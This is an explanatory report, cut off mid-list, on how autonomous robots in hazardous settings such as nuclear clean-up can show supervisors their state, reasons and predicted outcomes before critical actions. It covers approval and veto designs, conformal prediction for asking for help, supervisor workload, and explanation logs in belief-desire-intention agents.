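# Making autonomous robot decisions transparent to human supervisors before critical actions

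## What a supervisor needs to know before a robot acts

Engineers are building robots that choose some of their own actions, and sending them to places where people cannot safely go, such as wrecked reactors. A human supervisor usually watches from elsewhere. The supervisor may oversee one robot or several, and can approve, refuse or stop their actions. Transparency means that the supervisor can find out what a robot is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen, in time to act on that information. It is most needed before a critical action, which is one that would cause serious or permanent harm if it were wrong.

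Nuclear clean-up involves many such actions. Jin (2026) reported in *На аварийной «Фукусиме-1» в реактор запустили 22-метровую роботизированную «руку»* that a 22-metre remote arm had entered Unit 2 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where it will spend several months cutting structures to prepare for removing melted fuel. At Sellafield, a British nuclear site, engineers have tested a remotely controlled arm in a glovebox, a sealed container with built-in gloves for handling radioactive material. Gloveboxes can contain pipework, cables and sharp objects, and some are up to 60 years old, according to Construction Management's *Remote control robotic arm passes nuclear test*.

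Operators control these arms from a distance. If a similar arm chose its own cuts and stopped with its saw against a pipe, its supervisor would have to judge a cut that can't be undone from three camera pictures, the position of each joint and the force on the blade. The pictures would show the saw and the pipe, but not whether the pipe holds liquid, what lies behind it, whether the software has matched it to the right line on the plant drawing, or why the software picked this pipe over the one beside it. Going in to look is a poor option. World Nuclear News' *Simulator aids upgrade of Sellafield robots* explains that each time people enter a robot's work area there, they risk their own health and may damage the robot.

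### From goal to motor command

Several pieces of software, running at different speeds, put the saw against that pipe. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) starts its history of the usual arrangement in the mid-1980s, when most AI researchers divided a mobile robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. The roboticist Rodney Brooks challenged them with a design in which the robot reacted much more directly to its sensors. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a set of Stanford University course notes, this made robots quicker but left them with no good way to plan long-term. The compromise that became standard has three layers.

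The top layer plans. For the pipe, its goal might be to clear a path to a tank, and its plan might include removing whatever is in the way. A middle layer, the executive, turns the plan into a sequence of skills, ready-made routines such as "move to", "clamp" and "cut". *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) describes how this layer has grown over the years and now dispatches actions, checks their preconditions, handles failures and manages recovery. For example, it would confirm that the clamp is holding the pipe before starting the saw. The bottom layer moves the motors and corrects the movement as sensor readings come in. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans a building. Changing floors takes the robot a long time, so the planner should choose the floor, while the code for each skill handles moment-to-moment events.

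*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) gives speeds for two recent systems. In GR00T N1, a reasoning module runs ten times a second and feeds an action module that produces motor actions 120 times a second. In Ground Slow, Move Fast, a planner running twice a second picks a target point in the camera image, a faster network turns it into waypoints, and a conventional controller follows them. No supervisor can approve 120 commands a second. Supervisors have to approve something larger and slower, such as a goal, a plan or a single skill, without reviewing each movement that carries it out. An interface could draw the target point from Ground Slow, Move Fast on the supervisor's screen, but the reasoning module in GR00T N1 passes the action module an embedding, a long list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader.

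This difference reflects two ways of making decisions. A symbolic decision-maker applies written rules, goals or plans to explicit statements about the world. For example, a rule might tell the robot to cut a pipe if it blocks the route and the line is empty. Software can print the rule and the statements that triggered it, though the statement that the line is empty is only as reliable as the sensor data behind it. The best-known examples are BDI agents, which organise such software around beliefs, desires and intentions. A neural controller is a trained network that turns sensor data into movement commands. It may cope far better with a rusty pipe in bad light, but it contains no explicit statement that the pipe is empty. Any stated reason has to come from text the network generates or from a separate analysis of the network, and neither is certain to match what made the arm move. Many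 robots combine the two approaches. In a common design today, a slow reasoning module directs a learned controller, which runs on top of conventional motion control. The learned controller may be a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

### Approval, veto and notice afterwards

How much a message can achieve depends on what happens if the supervisor does nothing. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulators, sets out a ten-level scale of automation, from a human doing the whole job to a computer doing it all and not having to tell anyone. According to a later book chapter on O'Reilly's website, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. They never intended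 the scale to guide designers, although critics later faulted it for failing to do so.

Three neighbouring levels cover most of what a supervisor of robots will meet:

- **Level 5, act only if approved.** The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human agrees. The message that holds the action until then is an approval request.
- **Level 6, act unless vetoed.** The computer announces the action early enough for the human to stop it, and otherwise goes ahead. The time available for stopping it is the veto window.
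- **Level 7, act and then inform.** The computer carries out the action and tells the human afterwards.

Suppose the supervisor is looking at another screen when the saw reaches the pipe. The robot's message could have the same text at levels 5, 6 and 7, but the result would differ. At level 5, the arm waits for approval, and only time is lost. At level 6, the saw starts when the time to object runs out, so the supervisor's inattention has the same effect as consent. At level 7, the supervisor gets the message after the pipe has been cut.

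A robot can work at different levels for different actions. The arm could move its own cameras and report it later, but ask before every cut. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 standards, reports and papers, and reports a similar division in how they treat failures. The robot detects the fault and puts itself into a safe state, a human typically chooses the response, and the two carry it out together. The paper also relates the requirements to the ten-level scale, matching levels 5 and 6 to shared operation and levels 7 to 10 to operation led by the robot.

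### Three levels of information

The most widely used account of what the message should contain is the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory and described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). It builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. SAT applies the same sequence to what an interface shows about a machine. Its levels describe the content of a message, whoever makes the final decision, and are unrelated to the levels of automation above.

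For the arm and its pipe, the three levels might look like this. The details are invented.

| SAT level | What the supervisor receives | Pipe-cutting message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and proposed action | "Saw in position. Goal: clear a path to the tank. Next action: cut pipe 14 at the marked line." |
| 2 | Reasons for the action, and the constraints on the plan | "Pipe 14 blocks the only route wide enough for the gripper. Line judged empty: pressure reads zero, and the log shows valve 3 shut." |
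| 3 | Predicted outcome, chance of success and uncertainty | "Expected: the cut section drops into the tray and less than 0.2 litres of liquid escapes. Chance of a clean cut: 90%. Uncertain: no sensor covers the stretch beyond valve 3." |

The level 1 text lets the supervisor catch a cut in the wrong place or one that serves a cancelled goal. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) describes a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot. The hovering makes sense if the supervisor knows the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but it suggests a fault if the robot should be returning to base.

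Level 2 shows the supervisor the premises behind the robot's plan. The night shift may have told the supervisor about a leak in valve 3 that the log does not record. Without the level 2 text, the supervisor has no reason to connect that remark with pipe 14. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later statement of the model, describes an agent that displays the constraints behind its plan and an operator who tells it to disregard one of them, based on information the agent lacks. The leaking valve involves the same mechanism, except that the supervisor has to add a constraint.

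From Level 3, even a supervisor who knows nothing about the valve learns that there could be liquid where no sensor would detect it, and can ask for a small test hole before the full cut. The 90% figure is less useful by itself because the other 10% could mean a jammed blade or a much more serious spill.

Endsley's stages build on one another, but Chen and colleagues do not require all three SAT levels in every message. They suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and the projected outcome may be enough for a decision. That seems right when the supervisor can judge the outcome without knowing the reasons, as when a vehicle is about to drive into a ditch. It works less well in the pipe example, because leaving out the reasons would remove the valve log, the only line that conflicts with the night shift's remark.

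These ideas also appear in engineering standards. Mavridou and colleagues quote a NASA technical standard that requires a robotic system to give its operator the system's state and a projection of its future state, with an assessment of the projection's uncertainty. The standard also requires decision aids to provide rationales and the consequences of potential actions. Together, these cover most of SAT's requirements.

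### Explanations on request and accident records

*System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) calls "transparency" a "suitcase word" because it has so many meanings. Exoskeleton designers, for example, call a machine transparent when the wearer cannot feel its resistance. Two other meanings are more closely related to the supervisor's problem and easier to confuse with it.

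One is explanation, which answers a question about a decision, typically why the system did one thing and not another. Some researchers have defined transparency as the robot giving such answers, but Lyons considered that too narrow. A supervisor who suspects nothing about valve 3 will not ask why the software classified the line as empty. The level 2 message is part of transparency in the sense used here because it provides that explanation before the cut, without the supervisor having to ask.

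The other meaning concerns evidence for investigators. Alonso and de la Puente describe a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can establish how and why an accident happened. Such a recorder could store every pressure reading of the past year without helping the supervisor in the minute before the cut. Mavridou and colleagues classify these matters separately. Of their 361 requirements, 6 concern saving data and making them available, 35 concern the visibility of the system's status, and 23 concern decision transparency, meaning why the robot recommends an action and what would follow from it.

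### A faithful message, in time to use it

To prevent a wrong cut, a message must be faithful, meaning it reports what actually determined the action. The supervisor must also be able to use it before the action happens.

A layered robot can fail the first condition even when the message on the screen describes its planner accurately. For example, the planner may select pipe 14 for exactly the reasons displayed, but the neural controller below it may then guide the saw to pipe 15, which looks much the same. The risk is greater when a network makes the whole decision, because the displayed reason may be a plausible sentence with little connection to the movement.

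A faithful message can still be false. "Line judged empty" is faithful if that judgement led to the cut, even when the line is full. A supervisor is most useful in this situation, because a person with better information can correct a mistaken premise shown on the screen. If the message is unfaithful and cites a valve that had nothing to do with the decision, the supervisor checks the valve, finds it sound, and approves the cut without seeing the mistaken premise.

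The second condition is that the supervisor has enough time and attention to use the message. A person has to notice it, read it, compare it with what else they know and press a button, perhaps while two other robots are also waiting. Each added line takes time to read, and Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information on the display. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early experiments and found no clear answer on how much to show. Improving the display cannot correct an unfaithful message, and four seconds is too little time to read even a faithful one.

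The supervisor's confidence is also not a good sign that both conditions hold. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to increase with transparency. If the extra information reveals that the machine is unreliable, the supervisor should trust it less. They look instead for supervisors to accept the machine's proposals when these are right and override them when they are wrong. A supervisor who approves every cut would accept all the right proposals but override none of the wrong ones.

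## Choosing which actions to show and how much time to give

A supervisor who gets a message before every action will soon start approving without reading. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of designs for software agents, calls this approval fatigue. It also notes that too few messages can allow irreversible damage. Engineers therefore have to choose which actions produce a message. They can list the hazardous actions in advance, calculate how much the choice of action matters at each moment, or measure how uncertain the robot's software is.

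### Lists of hazardous actions

The simplest way to choose which actions to show a supervisor is to list the robot's actions and sort them by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if wrong. Rules block some actions outright and allow low-risk ones, and a human decides the rest. For the pipe-cutting arm, moving a camera might need no approval and cutting a pipe might always need it, while a rule forbids cutting any line that the plant drawing marks as live.

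In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put a layer of this kind between a robot's planning software and its skills. The layer checks each action against written rules, which can require a human's approval, for example where people share the robot's workspace. In 1,000 simulated trials, it stopped about 96% of unauthorised actions. This suggests that the layer usually applies its rules, but it is little evidence of whether engineers will label the right actions as high-risk or whether real supervisors will approve the right ones.

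Labelling actions as hazardous is hard because the danger often depends on the scene. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose AI models as robot planners on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a physical arm. One model, GPT-6 Astra, carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Few engineers would list "move cup" as a hazardous action. The models' harm rates ranged from 9% to 77%, counting potential harm such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

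The safeguard that Zhu and colleagues propose, also called LEASH, checks every action against the current camera images, then checks again just before certain operations, such as pouring or opening the gripper, because the scene can change while a skill is running. In one test task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell to put in the basket. A human approval can go out of date in the same way, so the arm should ask about pipe 14 when the saw is in position, and ask again if anything relevant changes.

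These checks are automatic, and when one rejects an action, the planner looks for another. An engineer could send rejected actions to a supervisor instead. Either way, the checks need to be fast. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and each task needed ten or more checks, so Zhu and colleagues switched to faster models that return only a score.

### Critical states

A robot can also estimate how much its next choice matters. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed a test for robots that learn by trial and reward. Many such robots learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. A situation is critical if the best action is worth much more than the average one:

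max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The maximum and the average cover all the actions available in s, and the engineers choose the threshold t. The table applies the test to the arm with invented values and t = 40. The four actions are cutting pipe 14 (correct), cutting pipe 15 (wrong), waiting and backing away.

| Situation | Values of the four actions | Average | Best minus average | Critical? |
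|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm in open space, no pipe in reach | 80, 79, 79, 78 | 79 | 1 | No |
| Saw between pipes 14 and 15 | 80, −60, 20, 20 | 15 | 65 | Yes |
| Same position, but the network wrongly rates pipe 15 as safe to cut | 80, 76, 20, 20 | 49 | 31 | No |
| Blade jammed, every option bad | −70, −72, −72, −74 | −72 | 2 | No |

The second row is the case the test is meant for. The third shows the test's main weakness as an alarm, which is that the values come from the same network that may be about to make the mistake. If the network has not learned that pipe 15 is dangerous, its values will not mark the choice as important. In the fourth row, the supervisor would certainly want a message, but the test gives none because no action is much better than the others.

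Huang and colleagues also describe a version that needs no value estimates. It counts a situation as critical when the network puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. They found this version less reliable in practice. Both versions work best with a training method that rewards the network for acting randomly wherever the choice makes little difference. With ordinary training, a network may settle on a single action in each situation, which makes every situation look critical.

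The study used critical states to introduce people to a robot before it started work, rather than as live alerts. The researchers trained two networks to drive on a simulated highway, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed at similar rates, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the second network failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty online participants saw each network's behaviour in ten critical states, in random states, or in a one-minute recording. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen the critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take control from the worse network.

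In an experiment with the video game Pong, almost half of the participants who had seen the network act correctly in a critical situation still chose to take over in a similar one.

### Measuring uncertainty with conformal prediction

A language model that plans for a robot can give a probability for each possible next step, but it often gives high probabilities to wrong ones. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns such unreliable numbers into a set of options with a known error rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to build KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should consult a person. Here is how it would work for the arm, with invented numbers:

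1. The language model suggests four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
2. Before the robot starts work, engineers collect example situations and label the correct option in each. An example's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly. Suppose there are 19 examples.
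3. The engineers choose an acceptable error rate ε, such as 10%, and sort the N scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off, called a quantile, is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th score happens to be 0.72.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.
5. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. If there are several, it asks the supervisor to choose, and the supervisor halts the robot if the right option is missing.

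Suppose the model gives 0.55 to cutting pipe 14, 0.31 to cutting pipe 15, and less than 0.1 to each of the others. Two options pass, so the robot asks which pipe to cut. If the model gives 0.93 to pipe 14, only that option passes, so the robot starts the saw.

The 90% guarantee comes from a ranking argument. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being at or below the cut-off, which puts the correct option in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, though poor probabilities usually lead to larger sets and more questions. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by its worst step so that the error rate applies to the whole task.

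Labeling the 400 examples used took between 1.5 and 4 hours. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person while knowing only some of that person's preferences. The target was 75% success, and the arm succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials.

In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with a target of 85% had a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen step, that the model's text input describes the scene correctly, and that the human answers accurately. The robot asked for help in 67% of cases. With a weaker language model, GPT-3.5, tested without the physical robot, plan success stayed at 87% because the supervisor helped more often, in 86% of cases.

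### Later systems that ask for help

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trained a small language model to produce smaller sets so that the robot would ask fewer questions. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, the robot needed help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The target made a larger difference than the training method. With the same model, the robot asked for help at 1.0% of steps with an 85% target and at 13.3% with a 96% target.

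*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any step it chooses. The system generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, describes the outcomes in words, and adds the option "none of the above". If only one outcome passes the cut-off, the robot acts. If several options pass, it asks a question, and if only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to correct its movements. In a task of putting a cup into one of two bins, people had to help with about 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when they watched the robot and stepped in whenever they saw fit.

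The method is harder to apply to a vision-language-action model, which produces long sequences of movement commands rather than a short list of options. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) set a conformal threshold on the uncertainty of such a model's output. The threshold caught 82% of the steps where an expert thought the robot needed help, but only about a third of its alarms were correct. A small network trained on the expert's labels caught 78%, and 80% of its alarms were correct. The network is much better for a supervisor because it raises far fewer false alarms, but someone has to label each step first.

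### Averages and confident mistakes

Conformal prediction guarantees an average success rate across all cases. Suppose the arm cuts 90 dry pipes and 10 that hold liquid, which are more dangerous. If it gets every dry pipe right and half of the others wrong, it is still right 95% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this problem, in which the method makes too many errors in one group and fewer than necessary in another. Engineers can calibrate separately for large groups that they identify in advance, such as pipes that have carried liquid, but they cannot do this for every individual case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact guarantees for each case are impossible without assumptions about how the data arise.

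The average miss rate also depends on how closely the calibration runs resemble the robot's actual work. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested a warning system for a robot moving around a room. When the robot started in the upper half of the room but no calibration runs had, the system missed many more dangers. With a quarter of the calibration runs starting there, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5%.

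The robot may not ask for help when its model is confidently wrong. Suppose a stuck gauge reads zero on a full pipe, and the model gives cutting it a score of 0.93. Only that option passes the cut-off, so the robot starts sawing without asking. Calibration helps with errors that are common among the examples. Before training, the model used by Wang and colleagues was confidently wrong throughout, so calibration lowered the cut-off until all six possible actions stayed in every set, and the robot asked for help at every step. But one stuck gauge among 400 examples would hardly change the cut-off.

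For this reason, irreversible cuts should stay on the fixed list however confident the software is. The software's uncertainty is more useful for deciding when to ask about actions that are not on the list. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes software agents that stop both before irreversible operations and whenever confidence falls below a threshold.

### When nobody answers

During a veto window, silence counts as consent, even if the supervisor never saw the message because the connection failed. The robot can avoid part of this problem by starting the countdown only after the supervisor's console confirms that the message is on the screen, although this doesn't show that anyone has read it.

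An approval request also needs a rule for what happens if the supervisor doesn't respond. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers software agents, suggests sending the request again, taking a safe default action or ending the task in an orderly way. A safe default is harder to choose for a robot. The arm may be able to hold still beside an uncut pipe for hours, but a half-cut pipe could sag or break while it waits. The robot should therefore request approval before it starts cutting. Mavridou and colleagues identify a category of requirements for failed handovers, under which a robot that cannot pass control to a human must keep itself in a safe state and alert the operator.

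The same guide recommends that agents take some recoverable actions without approval, then notify the user and let them undo the action. This works for editing a file, but Qin and colleagues point out that a robot may drop something, collide with something or use too much force, and none of these can be easily undone.

For most critical actions, the robot should treat a supervisor's silence as refusal. A veto window, in which silence allows the action, makes sense when waiting would cause harm or when the action is easy to reverse. If the blade overheats, for example, the arm could announce that it is withdrawing the saw and do so unless the supervisor objects.

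### The shortest usable veto window

A veto works only if the whole sequence from message to stopped blade finishes before the blade would reach the pipe. The times below are invented.

| Step | Typical time | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the message | 5 s | 20 s |
| Read it | 8 s | 12 s |
| Decide | 12 s | 25 s |
| Transmit the stop command | 1 s | 2 s |
| Stop the blade | 2 s | 3 s |
| Total | 28 s | 62 s |

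A 28-second window would be too short whenever the supervisor was slower than usual, which could be about half the time. A 62-second window would usually be longer than needed, since all five steps will rarely be slow at once. It would be better to time the whole sequence in trials with real supervisors and choose a window long enough for nearly all of them.

Even 62 seconds is enough only if everything the supervisor needs is on the screen. A supervisor who wants to phone the night shift about valve 3 will need longer. A "hold" button would solve this by stopping the countdown and turning the veto window into an approval request, so the supervisor wouldn't have to decide yet.

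### The supervisor's workload

The table also assumes that the supervisor is free when the message arrives. Whether this is likely depends on the total workload:

minutes of work per hour = robots × requests per robot per hour × minutes per request

Suppose one person supervises four robot arms. Each arm sends six requests an hour, and each request takes the supervisor 1.5 minutes. The supervisor then has 4 × 6 × 1.5 = 36 minutes of work per hour. Six arms would require 54 minutes. Seven would require 63, so requests would pile up.

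Delays become a problem well before that point, because requests do not arrive evenly. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and handling times, gives the average wait as

handling time × load ÷ (1 − load)

where load is the fraction of the hour that the supervisor is busy. With four arms, the load is 0.6 and the average wait is 2.25 minutes. With six, the load is 0.9 and the wait is 13.5 minutes. These figures are somewhat too high, because an arm that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. Still, the wait with four arms is more than twice the 62-second veto window, even though the supervisor has 24 minutes free each hour. A veto window that suits someone watching one robot may be useless to someone watching four.

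The supervisor's workload depends heavily on what triggers a request. If each arm plans 20 steps an hour and asks about 58% of them, the rate in Ren and colleagues' sorting experiment, it would send about 12 requests an hour. Four arms would then need about 70 minutes of the supervisor's time every hour.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests presenting related requests together. Five cuts on the same drained line could share one request, since the supervisor only has to check the valve once. The guide also suggests considering automatic approval for any type of action that users always approve. That is risky for critical actions, because a supervisor may be approving every request out of fatigue, without checking that the action is safe.

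### Approving plans and limits in advance

Some actions are too fast for either kind of message. A robot that has to catch a slipping pipe, for example, cannot wait 28 seconds. The supervisor can instead approve a plan beforehand, along with limits on how the robot carries it out. For the arm, an approval might read:

- Cut pipes 12, 13 and 14, in that order, within 5 millimetres of the marked lines.
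- Keep the force on the blade below 40 newtons.
- Withdraw the saw if the tray sensor detects liquid.
- Ask again after 30 minutes, or if any valve on the line moves.

These numbers are invented too. The first three lines let the arm make fast corrections without asking. The last line prevents an old approval from covering a new situation. LEASH uses a similar idea, which Zhu and colleagues call a lease. The planner gets permission to move the robot only for the current task, action or monitored operation.

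Reviewing critical states, the situations where the choice of action matters most, before deployment can help the supervisor decide how wide to make the limits. The supervisor might approve three cuts at once if the software has handled this kind of pipe correctly in those states, but should approve each cut separately if it has confused neighbouring pipes.

Limits can also tighten automatically. *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set how many planned movements a robot commits to at a time. When the forecast is uncertain, the robot commits to fewer movements, or to none. This reduces risk without requiring an answer from the supervisor, so it suits fast work.

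Limits still need a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the action and can stop it. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, when conditions changed during an action, the robot always continued unsafely without their layer and still did so in 22% of cases with it. A supervisor who approves a 40-newton limit is relying on the monitor to detect when the force exceeds it, and should set the limit low enough that a late stop does no serious harm.

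## Decision-makers built from explicit beliefs, goals and plans

A request for approval to cut pipe 14 has to include the reasons for the cut. A symbolic decision-maker can provide them by recording every condition it tests, although the record covers only the choice of pipe 14, not the movement of the saw.

### How a BDI agent chooses an action

A BDI agent stores its beliefs, desires and intentions as separate data. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) defines beliefs as the agent's possibly incomplete or incorrect information about itself, other agents and its environment. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. In practice, an intention also includes the plan the agent has adopted to reach the goal.

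Engineers write the plans in advance, in programming languages such as AgentSpeak, Jason and GWENDOLEN. Each plan has a trigger, which is the event that makes the plan worth considering, a context condition, which must be true for the agent to use it, and a body, which lists the steps. A plan for the arm might look like this:

```
plan cut_pipe(P)
  trigger:  new goal clear_path(tank)
  context:  blocks(P, path) and empty(line_of(P))
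  body:     move_saw_to(P); clamp(P); request_approval(P); cut(P)
```

The agent repeats the following cycle for as long as it runs:

1. Software turns new sensor readings into beliefs. A pressure reading of zero on line 3 becomes the belief "line 3 is empty".
2. The agent looks for plans whose trigger matches a new goal or a changed belief. The goal of clearing a path to the tank matches two plans, cutting a pipe and going round it.
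3. The agent tests each matching plan's context condition against its beliefs. Going round requires a gap of 45 centimetres, and the gap measures 38, so only cutting remains.
4. The agent adopts one of the remaining plans, which becomes an intention.
5. The agent carries out the next step of an intention.

A step can be a goal with its own plans. Clamping the pipe, for example, may have one plan for a clean pipe and another for a rusty one. An intention is therefore often a stack, with the overall goal at the bottom and the current step at the top. Reading down the stack gives the purpose of each step. The arm is closing the clamp so that it can cut pipe 14, and it will cut pipe 14 to clear a path to the tank.

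### Answering "why" from the log

*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes the usual way to explain a BDI agent's actions. The agent keeps a log of its past beliefs, goals and actions. When someone asks about an action, an algorithm searches the log and selects the beliefs and goals that belong in the answer. For the arm, the log might support these answers:

| Step in the cycle | Log entry | Question it answers |
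|---|---|---|
| Sensor data become a belief | Gauge 3 reads 0, so line 3 is empty | Why does the software treat the line as empty? |
| A goal triggers plans | Goal: clear path to tank. Plans found: cut pipe, go round | What other options did the agent have? |
| The agent tests conditions | "Go round" rejected: gap is 38 cm, needs 45 cm | Why not go round? |
| A plan becomes an intention | Adopted: cut pipe 14 | What will the arm do next? |
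| An action follows | Saw moved to pipe 14 | What has it done so far? |

These answers are faithful because the log contains the conditions the program tested. The log also records which gauge the belief came from, so the supervisor knows what to check.

A complete answer can be long. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can use a kitchen machine, which requires a staff card, visit a colleague called Ann who has a coffee machine, or go to a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

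- It had the goal of getting kitchen coffee.
- Its own card was available.
- A staff card of some kind was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The answer to "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" keeps only two parts of the full explanation, that the agent's own card was available and that it preferred to use it. Winikoff's algorithm removes the goals and conditions that apply equally to both options, along with choices unrelated to the difference between them. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, the median length of these shorter answers stayed roughly constant once the full answers had more than ten parts.

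The shorter answer could hide a wrong premise from the arm's supervisor. Suppose pipes 14 and 15 belong to the same line, and the agent checks that the line is empty before choosing between them. If the supervisor asks "Why pipe 14 instead of pipe 15?", the answer would give the position of the pipes but omit the condition that the line is empty, because it applies to both. An approval request should instead explain why the arm plans to cut rather than wait, because that explanation would include the condition.

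### A rover in a nuclear waste store

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) applies these ideas to a wheeled rover in a store of low-level radioactive waste. The rover visits a series of waypoints and measures radiation at each one to check the steel storage drums. It must keep a set distance from the drums and avoid areas of high radiation where it can.

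A BDI agent makes the rover's main decisions, and a second component, the Explainer, answers questions about them. All sensor data, decisions and commands pass through these two components or are copied to them. Otherwise, part of the robot could act on information that the Explainer never received. Neural networks perform narrower tasks, such as classifying camera images.

In the paper's first example, the rover is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B when it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. The log below follows that example, with invented times, distances and names.

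```
plan visit(W)
  trigger:  goal reading_at(W)
  context:  route_clear(W) and drum_distance(W) >= 2.0 m
  body:     drive_to(W); measure_radiation(W)

09:14:02  goal     reading_at(B)
09:14:02  test     route_clear(B): true; drum_distance(B): 3.1 m
09:14:02  adopt    visit(B)
09:14:03  act      drive_to(B)
09:14:20  sensor   laser: object 1.4 m ahead
09:14:20  belief   obstacle between A and B; route_clear(B): false
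09:14:20  drop     visit(B), because route_clear(B) is false
09:14:21  goal     reading_at(C)
09:14:21  test     route_clear(C): true; drum_distance(C): 2.6 m
09:14:21  adopt    visit(C)
09:14:22  act      drive_to(C)

explain_choice(C, instead_of = B)
  find the entry where the agent dropped or rejected visit(B)
  find the condition that failed: route_clear(B)
  find the sensor reading behind it: laser, 09:14:20
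  return "The laser detected an object between A and B,
          and the rover must not drive into obstacles."
```

Luckcuck and colleagues suggest also showing the operator a picture of the obstacle, which would help the operator notice if it is only, for example, a shadow or a loose sheet of plastic.

The second example concerns an action that the rover has not taken. A nuclear inspector wants to know whether the rover would break a safety rule, and asks why it can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The log contains nothing about X, so the Explainer starts a dry run, in which the agent evaluates the instruction without moving:

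```
dry_run(visit(X))
  copy the current beliefs
  add the goal reading_at(X) to the copy
  find a matching plan:            visit(X)
  test route_clear(X):             true
  test drum_distance(X) >= 2.0 m:  false (0.8 m)
  send no command to the wheels
  return "Waypoint X is 0.8 m from a drum. The minimum is 2.0 m."
```

The same technique could help the arm's supervisor before a cut. The supervisor could add "valve 3 leaks" to the copied beliefs and see whether the agent would still choose to cut pipe 14. If it would, the plan probably doesn't check the valve, and the supervisor would have a good reason to refuse the cut.

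A dry run tests one instruction under one set of beliefs, whereas model checking examines every possible run of the agent's program. Dry runs also require engineers to modify the agent so that the Explainer can trigger the agent's reasoning separately from its actions.

Luckcuck and colleagues had not built their proposed architecture when they wrote the paper in October 2022, and they listed implementation as future work. Their examples show what information an explanation would need, but not how well the system would work with a real rover or inspector.

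### Comparing a plan with an alternative

A BDI agent chooses among plans that engineers have written, whereas a planner builds its own by searching through possible sequences of actions. Engineers give the planner a model that contains the available actions, their conditions and effects, the starting situation, the goal and a way to score plans. An action is included because the whole sequence reaches the goal, ideally with a better score than the alternatives, so often no single rule explains why it is there.

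In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected 168 questions from 15 people about plans in three scenarios. About 90% of the questions were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. People most often asked why the plan included a particular action at all (75 questions).

The researchers answer such questions by making the planner try the alternative. In their main example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to put two pallets on shelves. In the original plan, Jerry delivers both pallets while Tom prepares the shelves. A user might ask why Tom doesn't pick up pallet 2, since Tom passes it early in the plan. The software handles the question in four steps:

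1. It turns the question into a requirement, "Tom loads pallet 2".
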